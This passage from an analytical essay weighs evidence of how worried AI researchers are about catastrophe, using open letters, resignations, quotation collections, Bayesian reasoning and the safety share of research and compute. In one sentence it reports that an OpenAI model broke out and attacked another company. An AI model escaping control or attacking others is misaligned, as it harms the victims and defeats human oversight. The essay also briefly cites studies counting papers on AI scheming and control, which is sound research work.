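| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The list that akrolsmir saved that day has slightly fewer signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The headcounts are less reliable than the signature counts, because some people leave old jobs on their LinkedIn profiles and others don't use the site. If the true headcounts were up to a quarter lower or higher, the share who signed would be about 8% to 13% at Anthropic and about 3% to 4% at OpenAI.

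Google's row has a bigger problem because its headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while its signers come from all over Google, including a Google Cloud security chief who works with media companies. The 1.9% figure is therefore too high for DeepMind and much too high for Google as a whole.

More people signed over the next few days, but even if all 1,324 signers as of 2 August had worked at these three companies, they would have been only 5% of the combined headcount.

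None of this gives the share of researchers. The laboratories also employ lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed. The share among researchers equals the overall share multiplied by

(researchers' share of the signers) ÷ (researchers' share of the staff).

If researchers made up 80% of Anthropic's signers but only 40% of its staff, about 20% of its researchers would have signed. The 80% and 40% figures are invented, and outsiders can't work out the real ones because many signers gave no job title.

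The share of people who signed can also be lower than the share who agreed, because some who agreed may not have heard about the letter in time or been willing to sign it. If a third of Anthropic's staff had heard of it in time, half of those agreed, and 60% of those who agreed signed, 10% of staff would have signed. The figure would also be 10% if everyone had heard of it, only a tenth agreed, and all of those signed. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had focused on senior people, in which case many junior staff may never have got an invitation.

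### Why a missing name reveals little

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign the pause letter, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the extinction statement, as did many other leading figures who had not signed the first letter (Fortune, 2023). Their missing signatures in March did not mean they were unconcerned, at least judging by what they were prepared to say in public.

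Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 and "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed him among the notable people missing from the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Elon Musk was missing too, although he had signed the pause letter. Both men gave double-digit odds of disaster in 2025. A person who expects to build superintelligence may fear it and still oppose prohibiting it.

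People also decline because they think a letter is badly written. Mowshowitz has worried publicly about extinction for years, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he recalls refusing to sign the pause letter because it was "deeply flawed". Others may distrust the organisers or dislike the other signers. Some people sign but don't appear on the published list, because organisers need time to verify names and may publish only those they consider notable.

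The effect of what a letter requests is clearest when people at the same companies are asked to sign two different texts. Soon after the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted signatures from six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI and none at Meta or xAI. Nine months after the launch, more than 80 times as many people at Anthropic and at OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier". Concern had probably grown in the meantime, partly because an OpenAI model had just broken out and attacked another company. But it can't have grown 80-fold, so most of the difference must come from the milder request, the organisers' efforts and the employers' approval.

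A signature can be much more informative than its absence. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried about losing control of AI, and 10% of the worried people sign a letter about it but only 1% of the others do. Then 91% of the signers are worried, compared with 48% of the people who don't sign. The second figure is barely below the company-wide 50% because most people don't sign, whether or not they are worried.

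Not signing would be stronger evidence that someone isn't worried if everyone had received a personal invitation and signing were easy. If half the staff were worried, and 60% of them signed along with 10% of the others, only 31% of the non-signers would be worried. A sceptic who counted every non-signer as calm would still be wrong about that 31%.

### When the employer agrees

The risk an employee takes by signing a letter depends heavily on what the employer thinks of it. In June 2024 the signers of "A Right to Warn" criticised their own industry, and some feared retaliation. Quartz reported that OpenAI employees who refused to sign strict confidentiality agreements lost their equity in the company. Four of the thirteen signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any laboratory who gave his name.

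Two years later, 272 of the 330 OpenAI employees on the first day's list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier" gave their names. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer, which rarely takes courage.

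Endorsement can also attract signers who don't care much about the danger but may want to please a manager or join respected colleagues. The company has reasons to approve too, since the statement didn't ask any laboratory to slow down alone, and warnings about powerful AI can also serve as advertising. None of this makes the signers insincere. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both signed, and both later warned of extinction in much stronger terms. But someone with a much lower estimate of the risk could have signed just as easily.

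Whether a company endorsed the statement doesn't fully explain whether its staff signed anonymously. Mowshowitz mentions endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's signers were the most likely to stay anonymous, as we would expect if endorsement made staff more willing to be named. But the other companies on the first day's list don't fit this pattern.

| Company | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
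|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

Almost a quarter of Anthropic's signers withheld their names from a statement that their chief executive had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid being found by strangers online, and others may have worried about how signing would look to their next employer.

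## Reading individual statements and resignations

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and the list of names doesn't distinguish them. Six weeks later Coxon resigned from Anthropic while Hubinger stayed, and each explained his views in public. A personal statement can reveal more about someone's beliefs than a signature on a text others drafted, but only if readers keep track of what the person said.

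### A coding sheet for statements

A coding sheet is a fixed list of details to record about every statement before judging how worried the speaker sounds. The table shows a completed sheet for Hubinger's post, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

| Detail | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
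| Date | 9 September 2026 |
| Setting | a public post on X, in reply to a colleague who had resigned the day before |
| Outcome named | AI kills all humans |
| Time horizon | ten years |
| Conditional? | no condition stated |
| Speaker's interests | leads alignment science at Anthropic, which was weeks away from a share offering |

Filling in the sheet exposes small errors in news reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, called the estimate "unprompted", although Hubinger was replying to Coxon. She also reported that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan for the problem, but Hubinger had written that it was "not clearly on track to". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful and noted that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not an official Anthropic one.

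When Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct", he backed the claim that insiders take extinction seriously, but not necessarily Coxon's timeline. Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years.

Some statements contain two forecasts and need two sheets. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day as Hubinger's post, Christiano (2026) predicted that people would permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment. A footnote gives an unconditional estimate of a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year, and 15% over the next three. Someone could accurately report either that he expects people to lose control of such a superintelligence or that he thinks we will probably keep control until at least 2029.

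Taken literally, Christiano's two figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, because 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.85. He warns against taking them that literally, saying they express his subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model. Christiano was estimating loss of control, which some or most people might survive, while Hubinger was estimating extinction, so Christiano's 15% over three years isn't necessarily more alarming than Hubinger's "over 10%" in ten years.

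### How collections of quotations choose their material

Whoever compiles a collection of alarming quotations chooses whom to include, as with Slate Star Codex's list of researchers. ControlAI's collection has only twelve people under the heading "AI Researchers & Scientists". The rest of the list includes company heads, investors, philosophers and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The headings don't reliably show who does research, because Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, appears under "Tech Leaders" with Jeff Bezos.

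ControlAI also repeats the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 under the names of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Bill Gates, so a single text looks like four separate warnings. LeCun doesn't appear, and some of those who do aren't obviously frightened. Counting everyone named as terrified would include Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who appears there for saying that we should "prepare for, but not fear" AI succeeding humanity.

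ControlAI gives a date for each quotation, which helps catch mistakes in a less careful collection, the list of sources for an online video titled *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*. The list gives 2023 as the date of Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. ControlAI dates the remark to February 2015, so the list seems to use the date of a later newspaper article.

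The treatment of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is worse. In 2011, someone asked him for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction. He narrowed the question to extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI and answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The video's source list has an entry headed "Shane Legg, 2025", copied from an account on X. It combines this guess with a much newer forecast of when AGI will arrive and leaves out "I don't know". The next entry mentions 2011, but anyone who saw only the 2025 entry would think that Legg, now Google's chief AGI scientist, had just announced a 5–50% chance of extinction.

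Hinton put the risk above 50% in one remark. The list cuts a qualifier from that remark and elsewhere gives his estimate as 10%. One of LeCun's two entries is his claim that robots can't learn to clear a dinner table, and the item after it is a news report about a robot putting dishes in a drying rack.

Most of the entries are predictions or probabilities, and few describe the speaker's own fear. One that does is a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, who began an answer with "When I think of why am I scared".

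A fairer collection would start with a list of people, chosen before anyone looked at what they had said. For each person, it would give the most recent statement that answers the question, even if it is reassuring, or record "none found" if there isn't one. Otherwise, a researcher who has said 5% in nine interviews and 20% in a tenth will probably appear as someone who says 20%.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano in September 2026

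Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so he fits LeCun's description of "people who actually build AI models". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work.

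On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood this well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

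His criticism of Anthropic was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought its safety work was sincere, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He expected it to do so eventually, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He was also fairly hopeful that the race could be restrained. In posts printed in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said recent accidents had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. He added that preventing a global race might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

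Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears them "express fear privately". If he is right, public statements understate the concern at the top of these companies. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, offered some support when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

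Outsiders can't check either man's impression. Coxon named no one, and people at work may confide their fears mainly to colleagues who share them. The public statements he calls restrained aren't especially calm. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay saying the times called for "extreme caution". The best test would be to survey senior staff anonymously, asking each for a probability, and compare the answers with what the same group says in interviews.

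Hubinger's reply and Christiano's statement both came the next day. Christiano had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was joining its non-profit board and safety committee, and would attend the board of its commercial arm as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. So within two days, one worried researcher left a frontier company, another stayed at one, and a third joined one.

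### The sceptics' replies

Some of those who replied in Scripps News accepted that the researchers were sincere. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thought the experience of making a computer do something new was so profound that it "seduced" people into expecting unlimited progress. On his account, building AI could make people both more afraid of it and worse judges of the danger.

Others wanted to know how AI would kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning some observation could prove them wrong. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objected that designing a deadly virus is a small part of making one, because someone must still get the ingredients, temperature and order of steps right. He added that blueprints for chemical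 weapons are already public, but controls on materials stop most people from making them.

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replied that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares said that the method hardly mattered, because superintelligence would find methods humans can't imagine. He may be right, but he doesn't answer Khlaaf, because no failed scenario could count against his claim. Xing's objection is strongest against people who are confident of extinction within a few years. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may already have allowed for a good chance that the physical obstacles will prevent it.

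Neither objection bears on whether Hubinger believes what he wrote.

### What each person gave up

Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, meaning before any of the shares promised to him became his to keep. Vesting takes six months at Anthropic, and he had been there for four. The company's share offering was only weeks away, so his shares could have been worth a great deal, but Mills doesn't say how many he was due.

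Steven Adler's case is harder to assess. He left OpenAI in November 2024 after working on safety there for four years. In January 2025 he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", and that when he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would "even make it to that point". *AI Researcher Quits; Says He's "Pretty Terrified"*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, presents the post as his explanation for quitting, but the sentences it quotes describe how he felt two months after he left.

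| Person | What he did | What he is known to have given up | What he kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | left Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry | his job and all his Anthropic equity | equity in OpenAI; worldwide attention |
| Adler | left OpenAI, then posted | his job; no public figure for equity | freedom to speak as a former insider |
| Hubinger | stayed at Anthropic | nothing | his job |
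| Christiano | joined OpenAI's board | nothing | a say in OpenAI's safety oversight |

Adler's post comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "terrified", since he used the word to describe his own feeling, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave one and described himself as worried, a much milder word. Christiano, who put the chance of losing control within three years at 15%, wrote that he was "excited" to be joining the board.

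Coxon's timing makes his resignation more informative than most. He could have left on principle two months later and collected some shares. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. But Coxon still owned part of OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in AI companies even if, as he claimed, he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

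### Does alarm sell AI?

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that companies have made big investments that have to pay off. They therefore present their technology as "so dangerous that only I can operate it", and everyone else comes to depend on them. He also said that he could understand fears of losing control, so his complaint was about how companies use the fear.

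Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, calls the practice "doom-trolling". In an essay excerpted in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, he argues that companies talk about AI as an unavoidable force to escape responsibility for products they chose to build. The warnings might deflect blame even if they didn't increase sales.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, mocked the advertising theory in a 2023 post listed among the video's sources. He imagined an oil company announcing that it was wrecking the climate and asking whether anyone wanted to buy shares. The analogy works less well for AI, because warnings about AI also advertise its power, while damage to the climate doesn't suggest that a company's oil is better.

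If alarm were mainly advertising, we would expect it from people who own shares in AI companies, especially when those companies are raising money. Hubinger's post came at such a time, but its content fits less well, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful laboratory and he admitted that it had no plan for making superintelligence safe. Coxon's behavior is also hard to explain as advertising, because he gave up his shares and told people that the company was acting irresponsibly.

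In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity. When an interviewer asked in October 2025 whether he still thought so, he said yes. The 2015 statement is some evidence that his belief came before the commercial motive, though he may repeat it more often because it has since become useful.

### Reasons to keep quiet

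Worried employees may stay silent to keep their jobs, and former employees may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company that is usually tied to money. Quartz reported that OpenAI employees lost equity for refusing strict confidentiality terms, so people can lose a lot of money by staying free to speak. Coxon still holds OpenAI equity and has criticised the company by name, so whatever he agreed to when he left did not stop him from speaking.

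This pressure also depends on what somebody wants to say. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic while warning about extinction, but Amodei had been giving double-digit odds of disaster for years. They would probably find it harder to say that Anthropic should stop training models. At a company whose leaders think the danger is nonsense, even a mild warning could damage a career.

Researchers outside the companies also have reputations to protect. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that talk of superhuman AI produces "this sort of immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. A young academic could reasonably decide to let others speak first.

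These pressures could cancel out or leave a large bias in either direction. The pressures differ between companies and universities, as Field's interviews also suggested, so part of the gap between what company leaders and academics say could come from incentives rather than beliefs.

### Alarmed executives who keep building

In June 2025, Altman described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Four months later, he confirmed he still saw superintelligence as the greatest threat to human existence. The obvious objection is that people who believed this would stop building superintelligence.

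According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff keep building AGI because they expect someone less careful to build it if they don't. To use invented numbers, suppose an executive thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless rival leads and 15% if their own company does. By that estimate, continuing would reduce the danger by five percentage points, so an executive who is frightened of AGI could still sensibly help build it.

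But this reasoning is also very convenient, because it lets an executive become rich and powerful while believing they are protecting everyone, and rivals can each use it to justify speeding up. Coxon thought accepting the race required extraordinary confidence that there was no better path.

Other executives have different reasons for continuing to build AI. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he expected humanity to unite against the danger if it became serious enough. That could be wishful thinking, but someone who believed it could sincerely worry about AI and still build it. An executive's decision to continue is therefore weak evidence of whether they are worried.

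### Costly signals, with invented numbers

A costly signal is an act that involves a greater net loss for someone who doesn't hold a belief than for someone who does. Two employees who resign just before their shares vest might lose the same amount of money. But if one of them thinks the work could kill everyone, that person also avoids taking part in it and may consider that worth the money, while the other gets nothing in return.

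Bayes' rule shows how much an act like this should change our opinion. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people who work on AI are seriously worried about an existential outcome. Before we know what one of them has said or done, there is a 40% chance that they are worried.

| What the person does | Chance if worried | Chance if not worried | Worried people who do it | Others who do it | Worried share |
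|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes an alarmed public statement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| makes no such statement | 0.5 | 0.75 | 200 | 450 | 31% |
| resigns and forfeits pay | 0.05 | 0.005 | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| does not resign in this way | 0.95 | 0.995 | 380 | 597 | 39% |

The calculation for the first row is

(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.2 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 57%.

An alarmed statement is twice as likely from a worried person as from anyone else, so it raises the probability that the person is worried from 40% to 57%. The resignation is stronger evidence, even though 95% of worried people never resign, because it is ten times as likely from a worried person. It raises the probability from 40% to 87%. Staying in the job is very weak evidence of calm, because most worried people stay too, and it lowers the probability by only about one percentage point.

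The ratios would change with people's incentives. If expressing alarm were good advertising, more unworried people would do it. If their chance of doing so rose from 0.25 to 0.45, an alarmed statement would raise the probability that the speaker is worried only from 40% to 43%. If expressing alarm could cost people their jobs, few unworried people would do it. If the chance were 0.3 for worried people and 0.05 for unworried people, an alarmed statement would raise the probability to 80%.

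Non-disparagement agreements mostly affect how we should read silence. Suppose they halved the chance of speaking, to 0.25 for worried people and 0.125 for others. An alarmed statement would still raise the probability that someone is worried to 57%, because worried people would be twice as likely as others to make one. Silence would lower it to 36% instead of 31%.

A resignation is weaker evidence if the person gives up little or gains something by leaving. Some people resign because they are exhausted or have a better offer, and then give a more admirable reason. Others might want fame, which Coxon's post brought him. If the chance that an unworried person resigns in this way rose from 0.005 to 0.02, the resignation would raise the probability that the person is worried to about 63% instead of 87%. Adler's departure may deserve a lower ratio than Coxon's, but we can't tell without knowing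 what he gave up.

When someone resigns and also posts a warning, the warning adds little once we know about the resignation, because people who resign over a danger nearly always say so. Multiplying the two ratios would therefore overstate the evidence, giving a combined ratio of 20 and a probability of 93%.

An anonymous survey of current and former laboratory staff could replace some of the invented numbers. It would ask how worried they are, whether they have ever warned about AI in public, and what they gave up if they left. If worried people were hardly more likely than their colleagues to speak out, public statements would deserve much less weight than they get.

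## Measuring time, research output and money

Few researchers resign over AI risk, but all of them keep choosing what to work on. In 2023 Rob Bensinger argued that researchers' ordinary conduct didn't match their survey answers. About half of those surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI. He thought that if they meant it, the field should have looked far more alarmed than it did.

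His evidence about how the field behaves was his impression of how researchers talked on social media and in mainstream venues. He also paraphrased the survey result as a belief that "our work" might end in catastrophe, but the survey question was about advanced AI in general. A researcher who builds tumour detectors may not think of AGI as their work.

Bensinger offered four partial explanations for the gap. One is that researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. He used an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades. When a toll bridge is planned, revenue forecasters should assume half as many drivers as expected, but engineers should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a researcher who says AI will probably be fine may be making a cautious prediction when the decision requires preparing for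 a much worse outcome.

He also thought that researchers were waiting for an unmistakable sign of danger, that they assumed AGI would resemble the systems they already knew, and that extinction felt as remote to them as a myth. The assumption about familiar systems can explain why someone gives a low probability, but not why someone who gives 10% carries on as before. The remoteness of extinction fits the psychological evidence that fear depends on how vividly people picture a harm. All four explanations rely on the assumption that people who wrote 10% believed the risk was roughly that high, which some of Bensinger's readers doubted.

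### Waiting for a fire alarm

The argument about waiting for a sign comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but students with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people don't want to look panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute every sign until AGI existed.

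That prediction has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* points out that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and making art as signs that AGI was imminent. Machines later managed all of these, but there was still no general agreement that AGI was near.

But people have expressed worry in public without an alarm, as when more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Yudkowsky did allow that talk of AGI might become respectable shortly before AGI arrived, so a supporter could say that this is now happening. The smoke experiment is also a limited guide to careers, because leaving a room takes a minute and changing fields can take years.

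Yudkowsky suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about AGI was not what held them back. A survey could adapt this test by asking researchers how much time they would spend on alignment if half of their colleagues were already working on it.

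### Hours, papers and job titles

The most direct way to measure time spent on alignment is to ask researchers how many hours they spent on it last week. The question needs to include a definition of alignment and some examples, because someone who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes could honestly answer forty hours or none, depending on whether they count that work as alignment. People may also overstate the time they spend on work they are proud of.

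Publications are easier to check, but they measure time badly. Suppose a researcher co-authors ten papers in a year, two of them on safety. Safety accounts for 20% of their papers, but it took up most of their year if they spent eight months leading one of those two and only commented on drafts of most of the others.

Job titles are the easiest measure to collect, but they can put people with the same opinion in opposite groups. A count of Anthropic's alignment staff would have included Evan Hubinger but not Jacob Coxon, though both say that AI could kill everyone.

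### How much AI research is about safety

Estimates of the share of AI research that is about safety depend on what counts as safety and what counts as AI research.

| Source | What counts as safety | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | misalignment and dangers from frontier systems | papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 | 8.3% |
| ETO | making AI work as intended in real conditions, with minimal side effects | all AI research, with data to 2023 | about 2% |
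| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | safety and reliability | 9,439 papers on generative AI | 12.5% |

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading conferences by title and abstract, separating safety from fairness and general reliability. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS. The figures leave out blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where much safety research appears.

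ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety research, which includes bias, explainability and resistance to corrupted data as well as alignment, but excludes most research on privacy. *Still a drop in the bucket*, published by ETO, counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Despite the broader definition, its figure for safety's share of research is lower than the conference study's figure for 2026, because it covers all AI research and its data end before most of the recent growth.

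*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among those it examined. People can quote either 2% or 12.5%, depending on whether they want a low or high figure.

Even the 8.3% figure would be consistent with a survey in which half of researchers give catastrophe a 10% chance. If half of all researchers wrote one safety paper for every five on other subjects, and the rest wrote none, about 8.3% of papers would be on safety. The share would be the same if a twelfth of researchers wrote only about safety and the rest never did.

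Published work is an even poorer guide to what happens inside companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and concluded that OpenAI did much better than its reputation suggested. But it cautions that a list of papers probably reflects researchers' time better than a selection of blog posts does. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep capability advances secret, which would raise the safety share of what they publish.

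### How many people work on safety

In September 2025, one person estimated from the websites of more than a hundred organisations that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical safety work. The same person's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical category covered misuse and attempts to trick chatbots as well as misalignment.

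AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 authors to its 2024 survey, and 600 people would be 3% of that number. The comparison is rough because many safety researchers don't publish at the venues the survey drew from. The count also mostly covers organisations known for safety work, so it could easily miss a professor who studies alignment in an ordinary computer science department. Other errors inflate the count. One Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but a member thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

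The number of jobs in AI safety also limits how many people work on it. Someone studying recruitment for AI safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, and found that many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. A rejected applicant who goes back to ordinary AI research counts as one more person not working on safety, however worried they are.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

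Computing power is expensive and teams compete for it, so a company that gives a lot of it to alignment has less for other work. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, with a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The announcement warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling 20% "not a small amount".

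*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and the company disbanded the remaining team of about 25. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

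The promise was also hard to check because OpenAI didn't specify how the 20% would be counted over time. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, 1–2% in the first year would have been on schedule, but OpenAI closed the team before that year was over.

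OpenAI had promised the compute for work on alignment, not only for the team, so a proper audit would also count what other teams used for alignment. It would also need to calculate the 20% from the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the new total.

Headcounts need similar care, as the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had folded the researchers into its wider research organisation. A count of the team's members would fall from 25 to zero even if they had all carried on with the same work.

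OpenAI's failure to deliver is good evidence that its managers gave alignment a lower priority than they had announced, but weaker evidence that they thought the danger was small. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to focus more on testing models under development than on theories for making future models safe. They may have doubted that Leike's approach would help, or wanted the chips for products.

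### Why time does not reveal p(doom)

How much good a researcher expects to do by switching to alignment depends on how much they think their work would help, as well as on how worried they are. If they give catastrophe a probability *p*, and expect that spending the rest of their career on alignment would remove a fraction *f* of that probability, they would expect switching to lower the probability of catastrophe by *p* × *f*.

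The two researchers in this example are invented. The last column is *p* × *f* multiplied by eight billion, roughly the number of people alive today, on the assumption that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Researcher | *p* | *f* | *p* × *f* | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More worried | 30% | 1 in 100 million | 3 in a billion | 24 |
| Less worried | 3% | 1 in a million | 30 in a billion | 240 |

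The less worried researcher has ten times more reason to switch to alignment, perhaps because they are better at the work or think the problem is easier. An observer who ranked the two researchers' worry by their time on alignment could easily get the order wrong.

Salary can separate them completely. Suppose that switching would cost each of them $1 million in pay over a career, and that both would otherwise give this money to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. The donation would save 200 lives. The more worried researcher should keep the better-paid job and donate, because 200 is more than 24. The less worried one should switch, because 240 is more than 200. (If they also counted all the people who might live in the future, preventing extinction would be worth far more, and both should probably switch.)

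Most people aren't that generous, and a selfish researcher would have almost no reason to switch, however worried they were, because one person can do very little about a danger that everyone shares. With *p* at 90% and *f* at one in a million, switching would lower their own chance of dying by less than one in a million. This could explain much of the gap Bensinger noticed, even if the researchers are reasoning correctly.

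Skill affects *f* directly. Sarah, a researcher who replied to Yudkowsky's essay, thought people could already do useful safety research, but she was working on applications, "mainly because it's the job I can do". She also thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did, so we can't tell from her choice how much each reason mattered.

The model can also include the belief, common at Anthropic according to Coxon, that careful people should stay at the frontier. If researchers think their present job removes a fraction *g* of the risk, the gain from switching is

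*p* × (*f* − *g*).

If *g* is larger than *f*, switching would make things worse, and a higher *p* gives them a stronger reason to stay. If they think their present work adds to the danger, *g* is negative, and they have a reason to leave even if they would contribute nothing to alignment.

A survey could ask researchers for *f* and *g* as well as *p*, and how much pay they would lose. They would probably find *f* harder to estimate than *p*, but even an answer to the nearest factor of ten would help. A change in one person's work is better evidence than a comparison between two people. If a researcher moves into alignment while their skills and job offers stay the same, a rise in *p* becomes a more likely explanation, although they may instead have heard about a promising new method.

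### Alignment work without fear

People also work on alignment for reasons other than fear. They may find the problems interesting, have a grant to study them, or work for a company that needs the results to sell its product. For example, training models with human feedback was one of the main lines of OpenAI's alignment research, and companies also train chatbots this way to make them pleasant to use.

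Roughly a third of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* are about resisting malicious inputs, attacking models to find weaknesses, or building safeguards. A company would want most of that work done even if it thought AI could not cause human extinction. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers are mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine are about controlling systems that might be working against their users.

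Much of the growth has come from people with no visible connection to the safety movement. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, so the number of papers without a link rose from four to about 800. The true number is somewhat lower because the study missed some links. These newcomers may have become worried independently, or they may have followed a fashionable subject.

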